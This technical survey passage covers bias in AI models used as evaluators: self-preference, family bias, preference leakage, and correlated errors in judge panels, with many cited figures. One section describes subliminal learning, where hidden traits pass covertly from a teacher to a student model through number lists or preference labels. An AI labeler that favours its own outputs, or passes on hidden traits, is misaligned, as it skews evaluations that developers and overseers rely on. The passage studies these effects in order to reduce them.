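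Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising the wording of answers makes labelers favour their own less. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices. Each labeler then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the labeler's answer was wrong and the other was right.

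A third model replaced two words in the labeler's explanation with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the two versions. When choosing between its own wrong answer and a right one, Mistral Small 24B then picked the right one 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. Kimi K2, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.5-Air each gained about 3 points. Mistral, Kimi and gpt-oss-20b still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

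The next step was to remove the difference in style more completely. The labeler paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. If style were the whole cause, self-preference should have nearly vanished, but it grew. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the wording is alike, the labeler picks the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own. Removing that preference would mean separating a labeler's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. (The paraphrase may also have weakened the other answer, since a model that had got the question wrong was rewriting it.)

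Style still affects which choices labelers accept. The three stronger labelers accepted the rival's correct choice more often when the researchers paired it with an explanation written by the labeler.

Mahbub and Feng think replacing words with synonyms works because the labeler no longer recognises its own text. Their figures support this only loosely, since Mistral gained the most even though it had correctly identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the replacement. The new words may also have made the text less predictable to the labeler, and so less likely to be preferred. Some of the apparent favouritism that remains may be poor judgment, as Roytburg and colleagues' control showed.

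When the researchers included cases where the labeler's own answer was right, rewording raised accuracy for six of nine labelers but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. They reworded only the labeler's answer, whereas a fair evaluation would have to reword every candidate.

Removing formatting is simpler. Soumik showed labelers the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Markdown version 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and two human annotators 57%. Converting every answer to plain text removes this advantage but is a poor choice when layout is part of the task.

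### Scoring separate criteria

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room for taste, so it might be expected to reduce self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, with twelve models that served as both labelers and candidates. Their measure starts from the overestimation rate O(J, G). This is the share of criteria that labeler J marks as met, out of all the criteria that model G's outputs truly fail. It equals 1 minus the labeler's specificity on that model's outputs. The self-preference ratio is

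R(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over models G from other families

Dividing by the rate for other models allows for labelers that are lenient with everyone, so a labeler without self-preference scores 1.

Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, which contains instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve labelers had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and few were statistically distinguishable from it. On LiveCodeBench, where the labeler judges whether code passes each test, eight of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

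These two figures are compatible because the ratio compares error rates and doesn't depend on the total number of errors. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed, or 38.0%, about 20 times the average rate of 1.9% for other models' code. But those 128 mistakes are about 0.2% of GPT-5's roughly 70,000 verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy.

The effect on a leaderboard depends on the difference between the two rates and on how many tests the model fails. Multiplying them gives the extra credit a labeler awards itself, beyond its usual leniency:

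| Labeler | Own failed tests marked as passed | Others' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Extra points on own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick has one of the lowest ratios in the table, but it gives itself over three times as much extra credit as GPT-5 gives itself.

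A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for anyone to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12. When they grouped outputs by how hard the outputs were to judge, gpt-oss-120b's ratio ranged from 1.1 in one group to 8.4 in a harder one. Subtle mistakes may therefore explain part of the high ratios, but not all of GPT-5's. The rest could come from the model repeating the same misunderstanding.

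The third benchmark, HealthBench, has subjective medical criteria. The reference was a majority vote of five AI labelers. Pombal and colleagues calculated how far each labeler's score for a model differed from the reference, then subtracted that labeler's average difference. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points.

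Some of Gemma's 10.9 points probably reflect weak judging. Labelers that can't tell good answers from bad ones pull scores toward the middle, which helps a below-average candidate like Gemma 3 4B. Six other labelers, four of them from other families, also overrated it by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5 had the highest reference score, so the same effect would have lowered its score. Its 4.6 points are therefore better evidence of self-preference, though relative to other AI labelers rather than doctors.

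Self-preference was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault. Specific, checkable criteria are safer.

Pombal and colleagues also gave nine open models the same IFEval criteria in four formats: one criterion at a time, all criteria at once, a direct score, and a choice between two answers. Self-preference was clearly worst when the models chose between two answers. Rubrics and direct scores did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from judging each answer alone, not from the rubric. This fits a result from Ansari and colleagues. Their labelers always ranked answers side by side, and self-preference was 1.22 positions with five stated criteria and 1.26 without them.

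Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove every order effect, because a score can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a way to balance this effect by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, then averaging the results.

### Which prompts help which labelers

Soumik also compared prompts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes. The combined prompt asks for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, in both orders. The table gives each labeler's agreement with people, in percent:

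| Labeler | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined prompt helped Claude, Flash and Llama, but nothing clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gains may come from the number of ties moving closer to the human number. People called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, while Flash called 17 a tie with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined one.

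On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the combined prompt cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and hurt none of the five labelers, so it is the safest default of these prompts. It also weakened Claude's preference for Markdown. But these experiments date from 2025, and many newer labelers reason without being told to, so they may gain less. Testing a new labeler on 400 human-labelled pairs is enough to detect an improvement of about 4 to 5 points.

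Better agreement with people doesn't imply less self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval test, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio went from 0.98 to 1.63, though both ratios have wide margins of error. Yang and colleagues' method of voting separately on five qualities targets self-preference, but it removed only about a third of it.

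### What remains after these measures

Ansari and colleagues hid the names, shuffled the answers, corrected statistically for position and stated the criteria, but still measured an excess of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. In simulated consultations with patients, the excess was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

A preference for longer answers also remained. Among answers to the same question, those twice as long ranked 1.31 positions better on average, after controlling for which model wrote them. Longer answers may be more complete, so this preference may not all be bias.

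None of these measures can help a labeler notice a mistake it would make itself. Where a program can check the answer, as in IFEval and LiveCodeBench, running the program avoids the problem. Other tasks need a judgment from a different model or a person.

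## Choosing a labeler from a different model family

A labeler from another model family avoids family preference, which averaged 6.7 percentage points in Awuni and colleagues' data, but it still has biases of its own. Three of the four labelers compared in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favoured longer answers, while Skywork did not.

Models from different families also make some of the same mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 hard science questions, and all of them got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it consistently. The sample was too small to show that their errors overlapped more than chance would predict, but the shared errors are a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

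It can also be hard to tell whether a labeler is independent of the model it judges. A Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers has no link to OpenAI in its name, but GPT-4o may still favour its answers when labeling them.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this case. It involves a generator that writes training text, a student that learns from the text, and a labeler that later scores the student. Leakage occurs when the student's score is too high because the labeler is related to the generator. They can be related in three ways:

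- **Same model:** the labeler itself wrote the training text.
- **Inheritance:** the labeler or the generator descends from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- **Same family:** they are different versions or sizes from one developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had only learned to predict text, because chat versions might already have learned from another company's model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then served as labelers and compared the fine-tuned models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

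Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that labeler j gives the student of generator i, and let AVG(i, j) be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score is

½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

For example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins on AlpacaEval against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

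When the students are about equally matched, as here, the score is close to the gap between the two labelers' win rates (55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points). The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much stronger. If the students' average win rates were 20% and 80%, the score would be about 29%.

As in the crossed design, the students' quality cancels out of the gap, but the score can't show which labeler is biased. The score was between 11.8% and 27.9% for every pair of labelers that included Gemini, and 10–12% for GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later addition. It was close to zero for Llama paired with GPT-4o or Claude. A score near zero means the two labelers agree about the students, either because neither is biased or because they share the same taste. When three people judged 100 of the questions, Gemini's verdicts showed the strongest bias toward its own students and Llama's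 the weakest.

The researchers varied the relationship between labeler and generator for one pair, the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral:

| Relationship of labeler to generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
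| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training text for a second student, and the original model then judged the second student. Almost all of the leakage remained after this extra step. The low figure for older series is weaker evidence of low leakage than it seems, because the labelers were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker labelers make more random errors, which pull every win rate toward 50% and shrink the gap.

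Leakage rose steadily with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. The training method mattered more. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generator only picked one answer from each pair and the student learned from those choices by direct preference optimization. A labeler that supplies only preferences therefore seems to pass on much less of its style than one that writes the text, at least after one round of training.

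At least part of the leakage comes from the students' style. The labelers could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini labeler fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

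Prompting did little to reduce GPT-4's bias towards its own students. On human-labelled pairs that included a student of GPT-4, GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the opponent. The gap was 18.3 points with a warning to be impartial and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only a correction estimated from similar labelled examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

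### A provenance check

To find such links, a developer needs to trace three things: where the labeler came from, which models wrote or ranked the candidate's training data, and which base model the candidate started from. Each generator needs tracing too, since leakage survives an extra generation. Suppose the candidate is a Mistral model fine-tuned on text from GPT-4o:

| Possible labeler | Link to the candidate | Suitability |
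|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrote its training text | Unsuitable |
| A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Descends from the generator | Unsuitable |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Same family as the generator | Only if nothing better is available |
| Another Mistral model | Same family as the candidate, perhaps the same base | Only if nothing better is available |
| A Gemini model | None known | Suitable if it passes a behaviour test |

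If several candidates are being compared, the labeler has to pass this check for all of them. A link to only one candidate does the most harm because it biases the ranking.

A model's name may not show every family it is related to. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so labelers from both families are related to it. Other links are undocumented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although no public statement links the two. Two Llama models known to be related did so 97% of the time.

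Documentation therefore needs to be supplemented with a test of the models' behaviour. One test gives the labeler and the candidate a few hundred multiple-choice questions and checks whether they share more wrong answers than other pairs of models do. Another compares the labeler with a control labeler that has no known link to any candidate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests labelers for a dental hygiene coach, flags a bias only if the labeler differs from the control in the predicted direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. It uses Gemma 4 31B as its main control for family bias because neither student model is a Gemma. Like the leakage score, this comparison can't detect a bias that the control shares.

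### Similar mistakes under different names

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by behaviour instead of brand. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

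Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would do so. For example, two unrelated models that each get 60% of four-option questions right would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option 5.3% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 3), so their expected agreement is 41.3%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 70% of questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.49.

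The researchers used the multiple-choice version of 8,707 exam questions to measure how similar each model was to each of nine labelers. The labelers then marked the models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects quality, because accurate models resemble accurate labelers. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every labeler.

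Labelers tend to miss mistakes they would make themselves, so a labeler can overrate models from its own family even if familiar style doesn't affect its ratings. A labeler from another company is therefore little better than one from the candidate's own family if it makes the same mistakes as the candidate. The evidence is correlational because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without changing its ability.

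Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern. If this also holds for the models of 2026, switching to a labeler from another developer removes less error than it once did, and a panel of strong models has a lower effective number of votes.

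Dissimilar labelers also have an advantage in training. When small models labeled data for larger ones on 15 language tasks, the larger models improved more where the small and large models made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for their difference in accuracy.

### Hidden traits and shared base models

A labeler can also pass on preferences unrelated to the task, through an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out everything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the lists. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

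Preference labels can have the same effect. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number lists per prompt. A second copy scored each list by how much a system prompt mentioning a love of cats raised the list's probability. Training a student model to prefer the highest-scoring list to the lowest-scoring one raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9. The scoring rule was artificial because it isolated the effect of the system prompt.

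Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences across families and investigated why. Labelers from the other family still scored lists differently depending on their assigned animal, but they favoured different lists from the ones that would shift this student's preferences. Sixteen tests with larger labelers, some from the student's own family, also showed no clear transfer. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the labeler and student sharing the exact base model, rather than just belonging to the same family.

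*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how a trait passes from teacher to student. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's output gives the student a similar shift. Another model represents the same trait with a different direction. When the researchers shifted OLMo 3 7B along its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written when prompted to have that trait.

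The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In their best run with Qwen's default system prompt, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training and 12.9% without that system prompt at test time.

A different base model isn't a complete safeguard, though. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected comparisons from a real preference dataset by how well they agreed with a prompt describing a trait such as flattery. The selected data passed the trait to unrelated student models. Real text has far more content than number lists, so it can carry a preference that any model can learn. Checking only for the labeler's known trait may not be enough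 either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often increase more in the student than the trait the teacher had.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that, as of late 2026, transfer through meaningless data still usually required a shared base model. Choosing a labeler with a different base from the student's takes little effort and removes the best-documented route for this transfer. The larger risk in ordinary training is probably still a visible preference, such as one for longer responses.

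### Adding an outside model as a checker

Sometimes a developer has to keep a related labeler, for reasons such as cost or a contract, and can only add a second model to check it. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this setup with Qwen2.5 72B as the first labeler. Each question came with a misleading cue: a claim that most people chose a certain option (bandwagon), an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). The second model, which they call an auditor, read Qwen's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer.

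The researchers expected a checker from the same family to fall short because its similar training may lead it to accept the same faulty reasoning. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B check the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. With the expert endorsement cue, this pair got 74.0% right, compared with 82.8% when GPT-4o checked Qwen2.5 72B. With the sycophancy cue, the same-family pair did better, at 72.5% to 64.0%. Across all four cues, the same-family pair averaged 80.7% and the GPT-4o pair 82.4%, a small difference given 200 questions per cue. The two pairs also started from different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model family.

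The choice of checker made a much larger difference. These are averages over the four cues, and Qwen2.5 72B alone scored 77.6%:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy as a checker of Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |

Kimi resisted the cues best when answering on its own but was the worst at checking another model's answers. On bandwagon questions, Qwen alone got 83.0% right but only 40.0% after Kimi's check, so Kimi must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. It may have judged the other model's reasoning poorly, or the prompt or answer format may have caused the errors.

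No checker was best for every type of cue. GPT-4o scored highest on three, but GLM-5 reached 89.0% on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues therefore built a selector that uses labelled examples to pick a checker for each type of cue. It scored 88.4% on held-out questions, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o, but it needs the type of cue as an input.

Kimi alone did about as well as the selector (88.6%, though on the full set of questions), without a second call or any knowledge of the cue. On preference data, GPT-4o scored higher alone (58.5%) than when checking Qwen (53.0%). A developer who can replace the labeler should therefore choose the model that does best alone. One who must keep it should test that labeler on the task at hand, with each checker and with none.

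### What an outside labeler costs

The best labeler from another model family may be less accurate than one from the same family as the candidates, especially when the developer's own model is the strongest available. A less accurate labeler makes real differences between candidates harder to detect.

The provider's terms may also forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models. Such a clause may cover scores used as a training reward even if it doesn't cover scores used in an internal evaluation. Terms change and can differ between products, so a developer needs to check the current version for the specific service and intended use.

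Using another company's hosted model also means sending it unreleased outputs, which can reveal a new model's abilities and may contain users' data. A developer should first find out how long the provider keeps the data, who can read it and whether it is used for training. Running an open-weight labeler on the developer's own machines avoids this disclosure, but the model may be weaker and its licence may have its own restrictions.

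### A rule for choosing

A small set of human-labelled comparisons can put bias and inaccuracy on the same scale. Suppose the related candidate is X and its competitor is Y. Let p be the share of pairs the labeler gets right when people prefer X, and q the share it gets right when people prefer Y. If people prefer X in a share w of all pairs, the labeler will report a win rate for X of

0.5 + (p + q − 1)(w − 0.5) + (p − q)/2

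The middle term is X's real lead, shrunk by the labeler's mistakes, and the last term is the bias. The two cancel when X's real deficit is

(p − q) / (2(p + q − 1))

This is the largest lead that Y can have without the labeler naming it the winner. The rule is to choose the labeler with the smallest such figure, ignoring its sign. Here are three invented labelers:

| Labeler | p | q | Bias (points) | X's true win rate when the labeler reports a tie |
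|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to X | 92% | 78% | 7 | 40% |
| Outside, fairly accurate | 77% | 73% | 2 | 46% |
| Outside, weak | 60% | 56% | 2 | 37.5% |

The related labeler is right most often, but it would rank X above Y overall even if people preferred Y in 59% of pairs. The fairly accurate labeler from another family is the better choice, although it needs about twice as many comparisons to detect the same lead. The weak labeler from another family is worse than the related one despite its small bias, because its mistakes make the real difference between X and Y look much smaller.

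With 200 human-labelled pairs of each kind, each bias estimate has a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points. That is precise enough to reject the weak outsider in this example, but not to confidently choose between the other two. If the estimates are that close, the choice should depend on the provenance check.

Choosing a labeler for training requires a different test. When a labeler ranks several answers from the same model, any bias toward that model largely cancels out, but the labeler's preferences for certain lengths, formats or content still affect the ranking. A labeler from the model's own family that judges answers well can therefore be a better choice for training than a weak one from another family. To avoid leakage, the developer should then evaluate the trained model with a labeler from a family that was not used in its training.

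## Using several labelers together

A labeler from another family still makes its own mistakes, so developers often ask several labelers and combine their verdicts. Suppose each labeler is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three is then right 89.6% of the time, a vote of five 94.2% and a vote of nine 98.0%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes this effect. If all nine labelers instead fail on the same fifth of the questions, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one labeler.

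A panel also reduces family preference. If one of four panel members is related to a candidate, averaging the four verdicts cuts Awuni and colleagues' average lift of 6.7 points to about 1.7. If every candidate has one relative on the panel, the advantages roughly cancel. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all four labelers share, such as one for long answers.

### Counting effective votes

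The correlation φ measures how much two labelers' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Two labelers that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of them by chance. If they are both wrong on 17%, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

If the errors of k labelers each have variance s² and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their mean is

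s² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The mean of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ. At a correlation of 0.4, no panel of any size is worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

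The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs. In a simulation with independent errors and the same individual error rates, it would have been right on about 94%. The best single labeler matched or beat the panel on all four tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task on other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
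| Likelier explanation of events (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never agree on a wrong label. Unanimity is still useful, since accuracy was only 63.1% when any model disagreed, but an audit should include unanimous items too.

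Ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree, explain some of this overlap but not most of it. On 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and on MNLI they were worth 5.8 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. Rewording the prompt barely changed the models' overlap, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it.

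*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, reports the same problem in a study of more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time on a four-option question.

### Choosing labelers with different mistakes

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a larger panel at Amazon. They used seven models from different families, each with three prompts, to judge whether 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Five labelers from one family would therefore be worth about 1.6 independent votes (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.53)), and five from different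 families about 2.1 (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.34)).

In this study, "within a family" means one model with different prompts. Two different models from one developer may overlap less. In Kohli's main test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama 4 models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for models from different families. The table shows what these levels of overlap mean for larger panels:

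| Labelers | One model, several prompts (0.53) | Kohli's panel (0.391) | Different families in SynthAVE (0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Accuracy in SynthAVE followed the same pattern. Three labelers from three families averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

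Developer names are only a rough guide to which models will make different mistakes. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's main test each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. It is therefore better to measure the correlations on the actual task. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 human-labelled items.

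### Comparing a panel with its members

The earlier argument for panels relies largely on *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large models on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual labeler, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares panels with the best individual labeler.

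Both effects appear in Kohli's data. The nine labelers averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. The panel was 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 points above the best labeler, Qwen3 32B. Under majority voting, the best labeler has one vote in nine, so five weaker labelers that share a mistake can outvote it. Removing one labeler improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

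A developer needs human labels to know which labeler is best, and a panel is a safer choice than a single labeler picked without them. A few hundred human labels can be enough to detect a large difference. Suppose two labelers are 84% and 78% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items. The better one then has about a 97% chance of scoring higher on 200 human-labelled items. Detecting differences of one or two points, like those between the top labelers on MNLI, takes far more labels.

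A panel can also beat its best member. In SynthAVE, all 21 combinations of model and prompt together scored 95.2%, while the best single one scored 92.1%. However, the panel helped set the reference labels it was scored against. Each product description was generated to fit a particular label. When the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, the researchers accepted it without human review. An expert decided the rest.

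The panel counts as right by definition on the accepted items, so any labeler that disagreed with it counts as wrong. A human check of 400 of these items suggests that about 2.1% of all the reference labels are mistakes the panel shares. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. A single labeler's accuracy would be between 90.0%, if it had made the same mistakes, and 94.2%, if it had labeled all the mislabeled items correctly. The panel's advantage is therefore plausible but uncertain.

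The same check overturned none of 100 unanimous verdicts, a much better result than the 90.9% accuracy in Kohli's test. The task was more objective, and the generator's label also had to agree. Still, finding no errors in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### Learning weights from human labels

A developer can use human labels to estimate each labeler's accuracy and give more accurate labelers more weight. If the labelers' errors are independent, the best weight for a labeler with accuracy p on a yes-or-no question is ln(p / (1 − p)). A labeler that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, so it outweighs three labelers that are right 65% of the time, which get 0.62 each. A labeler at 50% gets no weight, and one at 30% gets −0.85, so its verdict counts as a vote for the opposite answer.

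This rule fails when the labelers' errors are correlated. Two copies of the same model would get twice the weight of one, although the second adds no information. A regression that predicts the human label from all the verdicts at once can learn to divide the weight between the copies.

Kohli tested a simpler scheme that weighted each labeler by its accuracy, which raised accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. This was a weak test of learned weighting because the labelers' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. Any five of the nine labelers still outweighed the other four, so the weights could change the result only in a few three-way splits. Weights that also accounted for the correlations between labelers raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

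*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares two ways of combining verdicts from a pool of seven labelers, six small open models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first, simple weighting, includes averages, reliability weights and regressions. The second, a joint table, lists every combination of verdicts and records the human labels that occurred with each. The table can capture patterns that simple weights miss, such as a labeler that is reliable only when two others disagree.

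The table needs far more human labels. If each labeler can choose A, B or a tie, seven labelers can produce 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, and an eighth would triple that number. For any combination that doesn't occur in the labeled examples, the table can only predict the overall average.

Simple weighting had the lower error in 16 of 20 tests with different benchmarks and numbers of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. These are the mean squared errors with the most labels, where lower is better and always predicting 50% on a pairwise task would score 0.25:

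| Benchmark | Labels used for fitting | Best single labeler | Table with all seven | Table with a selected panel | Simple weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.219 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.186 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
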